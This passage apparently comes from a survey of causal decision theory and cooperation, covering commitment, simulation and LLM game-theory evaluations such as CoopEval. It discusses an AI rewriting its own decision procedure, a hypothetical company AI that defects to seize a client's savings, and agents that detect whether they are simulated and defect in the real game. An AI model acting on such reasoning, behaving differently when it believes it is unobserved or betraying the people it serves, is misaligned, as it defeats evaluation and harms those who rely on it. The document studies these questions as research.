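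Edward McClennen defended a related view, *resolute choice*, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans she would carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best overall and sticks to it because she picked it. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. Suppose Row could pay 0.5 for a device that would force her to return Column's cooperation. If she is sophisticated, she gets 2.5 with the device and 1 without it. If she is resolute, and Column knows it, she gets 3 without the device.

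That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't show that a CDT agent can become resolute just by deciding to. If she still asks in the city what paying would cause, she gets the same answer as before. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers a man $1,000,000 if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him ill for a day. The man gets the money in the morning, whether or not he later drinks the toxin. If he knows that he will have no reason to drink it by then, it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend to. Row needs a change that will stop her from reconsidering, and she cares more about whether Column can see that she has made it than about whether it makes her later act "rational".

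### Intentions that leak

Row may not need to change her character if Column could notice her decision to defect. Halpern and Pass (2013) studied players who believe that others may notice if they switch strategies. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern 2014) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate. If Row intends to cooperate but switches to defecting, Column notices with probability α and defects too. If he doesn't notice, he cooperates with probability β, as he would have if she hadn't switched.

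Cooperating is worth 3β to Row. If she switches, the chance that Column cooperates falls to (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth 1 + 4(1 − α)β. She does at least as well by cooperating if

α ≥ (1 + β)/(4β).

If she is sure that Column would otherwise cooperate (β = 1), the chance of detection and retaliation must be at least 1/2. The minimum rises to 0.56 if β is 0.8, and to 0.75 if β is 0.5. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection isn't enough, because Column probably wasn't going to cooperate anyway.

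Here cooperating is itself the best choice by CDT's standard, so the rational disposition leads to a rational act. But this holds only until Column has moved. If Row can still change her mind after that, she will defect, and a Column who knows this has no reason to trust her, however honest she looks.

Capraro and Halpern work with games in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Their condition for cooperating is αβb ≥ c, so cooperation should become more common as b rises and less common as c rises, which is what experimenters have found. But in most of these experiments, people play anonymously over computers, where nobody can see their faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, and they mention studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people litter less and give more in public goods games. A CDT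 agent who knew that nobody could observe her would set α at zero and defect, so their suggestion explains some human cooperation as a habit that is reasonable in everyday life but not in an anonymous experiment.

In the later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), every ordinary Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium between translucent players. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, but an outcome in which only one player cooperates is not.

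### The successor a CDT agent would build

An artificial agent that can rewrite its own code could make a more thorough change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* examines what a CDT agent would turn itself into. Suppose Row is such an agent. At noon someone will make an exact copy of her, called Column, and the two will then play a single prisoner's dilemma.

If Row can edit her code at eleven, she is like the programmer who writes the code for both copies, so she makes it cooperate and each gets 3. If she gets the chance only at one o'clock, she still wants the same things, but the edit changes only her own move. She is then in an ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, so she leaves her code alone and each gets 1.

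The agent that Row would build at eleven does whatever would have been best, judged by the effects that Row's edit could have at eleven, so it does not always cooperate. This successor is nicknamed "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, it treats the moment of its creation as having a kind of magical significance. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor she would build. Any agents that the successor creates also use eleven as the cut-off.

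The cut-off arises because the successor inherits Row's view of what she could cause. Suppose Column will cooperate if he expects the successor to cooperate with him. He reads the new code with probability v and otherwise relies on an old copy of Row's. If the old copy makes him expect defection, Row should build a successor that cooperates with him if v is above 1/3. If the old copy makes him expect cooperation, v must be above 1/2, because a defecting successor would exploit him whenever he used the old copy. When v is zero, the successor defects in either case. It defects against a twin copied from Row before the edit for the same reason.

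None of this guarantees that Row's successor will reason well. If Row expected to meet the predictor who rewards alphabetical choices, and the rewards were large enough, she would build an agent that chose alphabetically.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain the twin case by distinguishing two meanings of "changing my policy". In the physical sense, Row changes what her own copy of the code does, but not what Column's does. In the logical sense, she changes what the code does wherever it runs, so Column's policy changes too. They also consider a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy without considering what the agent has already observed. It takes one box even when both are transparent, and by the same reasoning it would pay the driver in the desert. But it still defects against an existing twin, because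 it uses the physical sense.

### Blackmail with old code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a blackmail story to argue that the cut-off date matters. A researcher obtains the source code of a rich artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and he can predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a virus that, once released, will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

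Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it makes itself refuse to pay. The researcher then reads the new code and has no reason to attack. Up to this point, self-modification works as it did for the hitchhiker.

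In the other version, which the paper calls *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets its chance to change. He uses that code to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself and whether it will pay. Nothing the agent does now can affect his prediction. Suppose it thinks he will release the virus with probability w. Then an agent that pays loses $100 million × w on average, and one that refuses loses $150 million × w. Rewriting itself to refuse could only increase the agent's expected loss, so it doesn't. The researcher predicts this from the original code and releases the virus.

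An agent that was certain of the attack would even pay up to $49 million to avoid a patch that made it refuse. An earlier chance to change itself wouldn't have helped either, because neither a CDT agent nor any successor it would build gives itself a defence against people who work from its original code. But if an agent did make the change, the researcher could tell from its original code that it would, and would leave it alone. The paper concludes that designers can't rely on a CDT agent to repair its own decision theory.

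A causal theorist can reply that the agent made no mistake. The researcher formed his opinion from code that the agent can no longer influence, and an agent can't be blamed for failing to change what it could not affect. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a response to Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends the general principle behind this reply, that outcomes you can't bring about are irrelevant to what you should do now.

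Its main example is a Newcomb problem followed by a bet. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If she is confident that the predictor expected her to take both boxes, some versions of CDT allow her to take both and bet that the prediction was right, which leaves her with $25. Taking only the opaque box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have left her with $75, whatever the predictor had expected.

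But she couldn't have carried out that plan, because after taking one box she would have thought that the predictor had very probably foreseen it, and she would have bet accordingly. According to this response, she is like two players who defect on each other in a prisoner's dilemma, neither of whom could have brought about mutual cooperation alone. An agent should therefore, on this view, treat her own future choices as if another agent were going to make them.

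*Functional Decision Theory* reports that some causal theorists, among them Burgess and Joyce, accept that it is rational to want to bind oneself now and to regret the binding later. The paper calls it odd to consider a theory correct when the theory advises people to stop using it as soon as possible. The causal theorists' reply is consistent, but it does not protect the agent, who still loses $100 million to anyone with a copy of her old code.

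### Hidden dispositions and missed chances

Row does best if she looks constrained but remains straightforward, because she gets 5 if Column can't tell the difference. Everyone therefore has a reason to practise deception. Let p be the probability that two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward player exploits a constrained one when they meet. If half the population is constrained and p is 0.8, constrained maximisation stops being the better disposition once fakers have pushed q above 0.32.

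Some evidence suggests that people are poor at reading each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes experiments by Orbell and Dawes (1993) in which players could opt out of a prisoner's dilemma. Those who intended to cooperate did better when opting out was possible. But players who expected cooperation seem to have based that expectation on their own tendency to cooperate, not on insight into their opponent's character. Firms and countries may be easier to read, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

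An agent may also be unable to change her disposition. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how people come to internalise constrained maximisation. People can't adopt it just by deciding to, and habits take time to form. Row may not realise that she needs to be a payer until Column is already looking at her. She could avoid this by changing before she knows whom she will meet, but then she has to choose a disposition that will serve her in situations she hasn't foreseen.

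### Racing to commit

A player who can change herself can also make her threats credible. Row could do this with her earlier empty threat to give up 1 so as to take 3 away from Column if he defected. Now suppose that each player can become an agent who defects and always punishes defection.

If Row makes this change first and Column sees it, Column does best to cooperate, which gives him 0 and Row 5. Defecting would give him −2. If both make the change before either has seen what the other did, both defect and both punish, so each gets 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Suppose that if neither makes it, they become conditional cooperators and get 3 each.

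| | Column holds back | Column commits to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row commits to the threat** | 5, 0 | −3, −3 |

This is a game of chicken. Row does better by committing if she thinks Column has less than a 2/5 chance of committing. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits with probability 2/5, so they end up in conflict 16% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.8. In the other two equilibria, one player commits and the other gives in, and each player wants to be the one who commits.

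This gets worse because each player gains by committing before the other does, since a CDT agent who sees that the other has already committed will give in. The surest way to commit first is to do so without checking whether the other player already has, but if both players do this, they can end up committing at the same time. Becoming someone who never gives in to threats has the same weakness, because it deters only opponents who check for that disposition before they commit.

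Two agents who followed Gauthier's later test would avoid the worst outcome, since each would drop a threat that had failed. But their threats would then not be credible, and a CDT agent who expected to commit first would rather be disposed to carry out her threats.

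## Not knowing whether one is being simulated

A CDT agent that has not changed its dispositions beforehand can still have a causal reason to cooperate when it chooses. Suppose Row is a piece of software, and Column runs a copy of her to predict her choice before making his own. The copy's choice is then a cause of his. If Row can't tell whether she is the copy or the real player, she has to consider that Column may be about to respond to her choice. Her uncertainty is called *self-locating* because she may know exactly how the game and the simulation work and still not know which of the two instances she is.

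### A simulated trust game

Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss this possibility using the *trust game*. Column can invest $10 in Row, who receives three times that amount, $30, and then decides how much to give back. If Row knows that she is real and will never deal with Column again, she gives nothing back. Column expects this and doesn't invest.

Now suppose Column first runs a simulation in which Row seems to have received the $30, and he invests only if the simulated Row returns $12. Row finds herself with $30. She thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. She cares only about how much real money she ends up with, and she expects her other instance to return the $12.

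| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return $12 | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Keep everything | $0 | $30 | $15 |

If she is the simulation and keeps everything, Column doesn't invest and the real Row gets nothing, so she returns the $12. The $30 in the table reflects how CDT treats her other instance. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that a causal decision theorist assumes that changing her act now does not change what she does at other points where she has the same information.

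If Column asks for x dollars, returning them is worth 30 − x and keeping them is still worth 15. Row therefore returns any amount below $15 and is indifferent at exactly $15.

She also returns the $12 if she expects her other instance to keep the money. In that case the real Row would never receive an investment, so an instance that seems to have $30 must be the simulation. Returning $12 brings the real Row $30, and keeping it brings her nothing. Under most of the arrangements so far, expecting defection gives a player reason to defect, but here, as long as Column sticks to his plan, expecting that she always keeps the money gives Row reason to return the $12.

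When Column asks for more than $15, Row cooperates only some of the time. If he asks for $20, she prefers to do the opposite of what she expects her other instance to do. The only stable plan is to return the money with probability 3/4, randomizing independently in each instance. If he asks for $x, the probability is 15/x, so Column gets back an average of $15 per investment however much he asks for. He could do better by running two simulations and investing only if both return the money. Row would then think she had a 2/3 chance of being a simulation, and would return up to $20.

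Similar reasoning applies to Row in the prisoner's dilemma if Column copies whatever her simulation does. If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real Row, and her other instance cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and an average of 2.5 by defecting. But Column has no reason of his own to copy her, since he gains 2 by defecting once he has seen the simulation cooperate, whereas in the trust game he does better to invest once he knows that Row will return $12.

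### How likely she is to be the simulation

Row returns the $12 only if her credence in being the simulation is at least 12/30, or 40%. If Column always runs exactly one simulation, 50% is the natural credence. If he simulates her in only some games and otherwise invests without checking, it is less clear what she should believe.

Philosophers study this question through the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* answer 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she always knew that she would wake at least once. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, a third of her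 awakenings would follow heads.

Suppose Column simulates Row in three games out of four, and Row expects her other instance to return the money. Four games then contain three simulated instances and four real ones, so a thirder's credence in being the simulation is 3/7, or about 43%. A halfer assigns 3/4 to the games with a simulation and divides that equally between the two instances, so her credence is 37.5%. A causal decision theorist therefore returns the $12 if she is a thirder and keeps it if she is a halfer. If both of the halfer's instances reason this way, she gets $30 in one game out of four, an average of $7.50 per game, when she could have had $18 in every game by always returning the money.

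The rule that CDT combined with the thirder answer leads to good decisions is easiest to check when each act affects the total separately. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator who wants to stop trading programs from using a strategy that harms the market. The strategy is hard to detect in the real market, so the regulator runs copies of the programs in a simulated market and charges real fines when the copies use it. Suppose the strategy earns $10 in the real market, and the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a program once. A program that always uses the strategy earns $10 minus half the fine on average, so it should stop if the fine is above $20.

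- A thirder using CDT has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. It compares 2/3 of $10 with 1/3 of the fine and stops above $20.
- A halfer using CDT has a credence of 1/4. It compares 3/4 of $10 with 1/4 of the fine and stops only above $30. At a fine of $25, it carries on and loses $2.50 on average.
- A halfer using EDT takes its choice as evidence of what its other instance does, and so it also stops above $20.

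Conitzer and Oesterheld credit the general pattern to several papers, including one by Briggs (2010) and one of their own from 2022. They call it a first approximation because it depends on which versions of the two decision theories one uses. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer proved that a thirder who uses CDT always maximises her expected total in *additive* games, where the effects of her acts don't depend on each other, while a halfer who uses CDT sometimes does not. He didn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* likewise maintains that a halfer isn't irrational just because someone could offer her a series of bets that she is sure to lose overall.

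The trust game is not additive, because the simulation's choice determines whether the real player has anything to return. In such games CDT can go wrong even when the credences are beyond dispute. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her presses on the other two days match each other. Whichever button they are, pressing Right today gains her $100. If she follows CDT, she therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left.

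Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the best overall plan is always one that a thirder using CDT would be willing to follow. In Conitzer's example, that plan is to press Right about 15% of the time, for an average of about $221. But she would also be willing to follow a plan of always pressing Right, so CDT does not guarantee that she follows the best plan. Row doesn't have this problem in the trust game if Column always simulates her once and asks for $12, because returning it is then the only plan she would be willing to follow.

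### When simulation costs something

So far Column has followed a fixed plan. But if running a simulation has some downside for him, he would rather skip it whenever he is confident that Row will cooperate, and she may then take advantage of him by defecting.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out exactly what it will do.

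In one equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting because a 7% chance of losing $100,000 averages to a loss of $7,000, which is also the price of simulating. The company is indifferent between cooperating and defecting because cooperating earns it $25,000, while defecting earns it $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000. Compared with not dealing at all, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

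Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. At $1,000 she still simulates five times in six, because that keeps the company indifferent, but the AI now defects only 1% of the time. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she does better to walk away. Simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. At $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the company would probably defect and Alice walks away without simulating.

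The company in this model gives one instruction that governs both the simulated AI and the real one, much as a designer submits a program. An agent that chooses for itself may have to be simulated more often before it will cooperate. In Row's trust game, a designer who had to give both instances the same instruction would have them return $12 if Column simulated at least 40% of the time. Row, reasoning as a thirder and expecting her other instance to return the money, returns it only if he simulates at least two-thirds of the time. The designer knows that a simulation would reveal a rule of keeping the money, but Row may be the real player, in which case nobody would see in advance that she keeps it.

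Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. They give the example of two people considering starting a business and keeping the profits in an account whose password one of them chooses. If the other could cheaply simulate that choice, he would learn the password and steal the money. The person choosing the password would therefore refuse to go into business with him, so both would prefer simulation to be expensive.

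Their model also assumes that a simulation reveals the exact move, even if the other player randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities. In the trust game, Row could then return the $12 with a probability just over 5/6, which would make investing barely worthwhile for Column and leave almost nothing to cover the cost of simulating her. The paper mentions that a player who wants to be trusted might subsidise the simulation.

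### Simulations within simulations

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to defect, so simulating only one of them is not enough. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider a device that simulates the whole game and shows both players the result before they move. A single simulation does not lead to cooperation, because players who have just watched one know that they are real. They defect regardless of what they saw, so the simulated players can't influence them.

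The device works better if the simulated players also watch a simulation first, and so on down. To stop this going on forever, the device refuses each request with some small probability, such as 1%. A player may then see any number of simulations below her, but she can't tell how many levels, if any, are above her.

Let δ be the probability that the device grants a request. Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. With probability 1 − δ, Row is real, and defecting gets her 5. With probability δ, she is a simulation, and if she defects, everyone above her sees it and defects too, which leaves the real Row with 1. Defecting is therefore worth 5 − 4δ and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates if δ is at least 1/2. If the device has a 1% chance of refusing a request, δ is 0.99 and defecting is worth 1.04.

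The threshold is the same as for grim trigger in a repeated game, and Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are strategically equivalent. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. Only the real game determines payoffs, but the probability that a given level is the real one equals the weight of the corresponding round in the repeated game.

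Row's credence that she is real is also less controversial here. When she moves, she knows how many levels lie below her, and any run contains at most one instance of her with that information, so halfers and thirders mostly agree on what her credence should be.

Because of this equivalence, the drawbacks of repeated games apply here too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are very unequal outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use such a device only if they all expect to gain, since each would have to agree to hand over the decision to an agent that the device can simulate. Backward induction also applies again if players know the maximum number of levels, because a player who sees that many levels below her knows that she is real and defects.

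### When the reason disappears

Row must be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Suppose that in the real game she has probability t of noticing a sign that it is real, and that she keeps the $30 if she does. Column then gets back only $12(1 − t) on average, so he stops investing once t exceeds 1/6.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that a program could in principle be unable to tell whether it is being simulated, because it receives its surroundings as a stream of bits that can be the same in both cases. This is their reply to the objection that a conscious agent could always tell that it was not a simulation. They take more seriously the practical difficulty of making a simulation convincing. If two donors give a trusted third party programs that read a list of numbers and print a donation, the list is the only information the programs receive. If the programs had to make the payments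 through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the banking system.

Row must also care about the real outcome when she is a simulation. If each instance valued only the money it seemed to have, the simulated Row would keep her simulated $30 and Column would not invest. Threats against the simulation itself have the opposite problem. Elga (2004) describes a threat to torture simulated copies of a villain called Dr. Evil, which is meant to make him cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues point out that such a threat would not influence an agent that cares only about the real world.

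Finally, Column must learn Row's choice by running her. If he infers it from her past behaviour or from a proof about her code, her choice can't affect his prediction, so she keeps the money. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent facing a predictor that works by simulation takes only the opaque box if her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1/1001, because in that case her choice causes the $1,000,000 to be there. She takes both boxes if the predictor relies on a brain scan instead.

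A twin who is merely similar to her gives her no such reason either, even if she doesn't know which of the two she is, because the other player moves without observing her or any simulation of her. Kovarik and colleagues note that cooperating with a similar player generally depends on the disputed view that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating because one may be a simulation doesn't depend on that view.

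## Tests of the mechanisms on artificial agents

Each arrangement described so far gives a CDT agent a reason to cooperate. Learning algorithms and language models aren't programmed with a decision theory, so it is an open question whether they respond to the same reasons. Some researchers have studied whether these systems choose as CDT recommends. Others have measured how much they cooperate in games with repeated play, reputations, mediators or contracts.

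### What a program learns by trial and error

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn from rewards. Such a program keeps an estimate of what each act earns, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each act, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the program's probability of taking only that box.

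A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But under any given policy, taking both earns 5 more on average than taking one, and the program's estimates come to reflect this. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program keeps exploring, and if its estimates become accurate and its policy settles, then that policy must be self-ratifying in the sense used for CDT at the start, which here means taking both boxes. In some other problems the policy never settles.

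The same thing happens in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs share a policy of cooperating with probability c, but each makes its own random draws. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns c + 1 more on average than cooperating, which is the same margin a CDT agent calculates. The programs can therefore settle only on defecting.

The program gets this result without any idea of causation. Its random experiments change its own act but not the twin's, much as in a randomised trial. If the twins' random draws were identical too, the twin would defect whenever the program tried defecting, and the program would learn that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Bell and colleagues note that the usual Newcomb problem, where the predictor foresees the act itself, is an ordinary learning problem of this kind. A program that stops exploring early can also stay with one-boxing,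 because it never learns what two-boxing earns. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several other learning methods that lead to EDT-like behaviour. Whether a learner acts like a CDT agent therefore depends on how it was trained and on what its experiments could vary.

### Language models that meet a similar player

Language models learn mostly from text, which includes arguments for both causal and evidential decision theory (EDT). In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues asked a range of models a set of Newcomb-like questions and found that the more capable ones expressed attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. But a model's opinions about decision theory may not match how it acts in a game.

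Kundu and colleagues tested play directly. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models divided as follows:

- Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
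- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Its written reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two acts at every score.

GPT 5.4 mini chose as CDT recommends. Some of the other models reasoned evidentially, taking the score, x, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them. They usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating is then worth 2x and defecting 1, so cooperation is better when x is above 50%. In a few cases, a model assumed that a player who didn't match its choice would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2x, so cooperation is better when x is above 75%. The six models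 changed their behaviour at roughly these two thresholds.

Other results fit EDT less well. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and a Qwen model also cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which would not give an evidential decision theorist enough reason to cooperate.

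The source of the similarity score mattered more when the researchers calculated it from the models' actual answers. The models agreed so little on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, that they almost always defected. When the score came from moral questions or a personality test, they agreed enough to gain about 72% of what full cooperation would have added.

### Five arrangements and four dilemmas

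CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of the mechanisms. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned step by step before answering and one that didn't. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points. They left the names of the games out of the prompts and gave the acts neutral labels, to make it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

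The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both prices down to 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.
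- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool. The pool grows by half and is then split equally.

Under repetition, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round. In the basic form they saw their partner's recent rounds, and in the fuller form they also saw recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or a set of payments, all the players voted, and the winning proposal was put in place. Players could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

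The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
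| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Every mechanism raised the average payoff, and contracts raised it most. But the mechanisms' ranking varied between games, and repetition did best in the trust game, where most models had trouble writing a contract that worked.

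Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

### Why the same guarantee gave different results

Tewolde and colleagues proved a theorem that covers all these mechanisms except the basic form of reputation. If an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, the players can reach it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. They can also reach it with repetition or the fuller form of reputation if δ is high enough.

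The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each mechanism. The players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. Under reputation, the standing rule determines whom they punish. The mediator and the contract are of the kinds described earlier.

With only three rounds of history visible, players can't always work out who is in good standing. For this version, and for the basic form of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The incentive to cooperate is still strong enough, because a player who defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 and then loses 1 in each of at least the next three rounds. At δ = 0.8, those losses are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95.

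But the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and universal defection is still an equilibrium too. The mechanisms differ in how much a player must expect of the others before cooperating is the better choice.

Once a good contract is in force, a player doesn't need to predict what the others will do, because cooperating is best either way. One good proposal can be enough for the whole group. The models' contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Players nearly always accepted the winning contract.

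Mediation requires slightly more of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified an act as dominant but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

Under repetition, each player has to start cooperating and expect the others to reciprocate, and cannot simply adopt another player's good proposal. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. In a group of three, one player who does this can spoil cooperation for the other two.

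Reputation supports cooperation only if a player expects strangers to read her record and reward a good one. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the last round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A player therefore gained less from a good record than the theory assumes. The fuller form of reputation gives players the extra information they need to tell justified defections from unjustified ones, but this information made cooperation rarer.

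Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ from 0.7 to 0.9 and the visible history from two to four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition, neither change made much difference. The small effect of δ is not very surprising, because all the tested values are above both the threshold at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs (1/2) and the threshold at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant (2/3). The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would stop cooperating if δ were below these thresholds. Under reputation, however, the models cooperated *more* when δ was lower, although a CDT agent then has less to lose by defecting.

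### The reasons the models gave

GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and marked which of 15 kinds of justification it contained. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Under repetition and reputation, the models also often mentioned trust or influencing what others would do later. Concern for the total payoff was rare. The models appear to have cooperated for the kind of reason that counts under CDT.

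This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated view of a game doesn't always determine how it plays. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 per round to a shared pool for ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. When the researchers asked separately which plan had the higher expected payoff, three of the five models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with p, but their contributions hardly changed between low and high p.

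### Letting the better-paid models spread

Cooperation in a mixed group could be fragile if the models that defect earn the most. To test this, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more gained a larger share. The average payoff fell to 0.02 with no mechanism, but rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. They left out reputation because players in that setting don't have fixed opponents whose payoffs could be compared in this way.

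The models didn't learn during this simulation. Their average payoffs against each other stayed fixed, and only their shares changed. Models that played erratically, such as GPT-4o, lost share, which left the others with more reliable partners. Some models also did well only at first. Under contracts in the public goods game, for example, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest to second-lowest. The simulation therefore describes what might happen if users kept switching to whichever of these six models earned more, but not what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit the survivors.

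Huynh and colleagues found that selection can also work against cooperation. In their game, a player who contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than the others in the same group, even if the group fails. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. The game had no contracts or mediators, so it doesn't contradict CoopEval, but it shows that the result can depend on whom the players compare themselves with.

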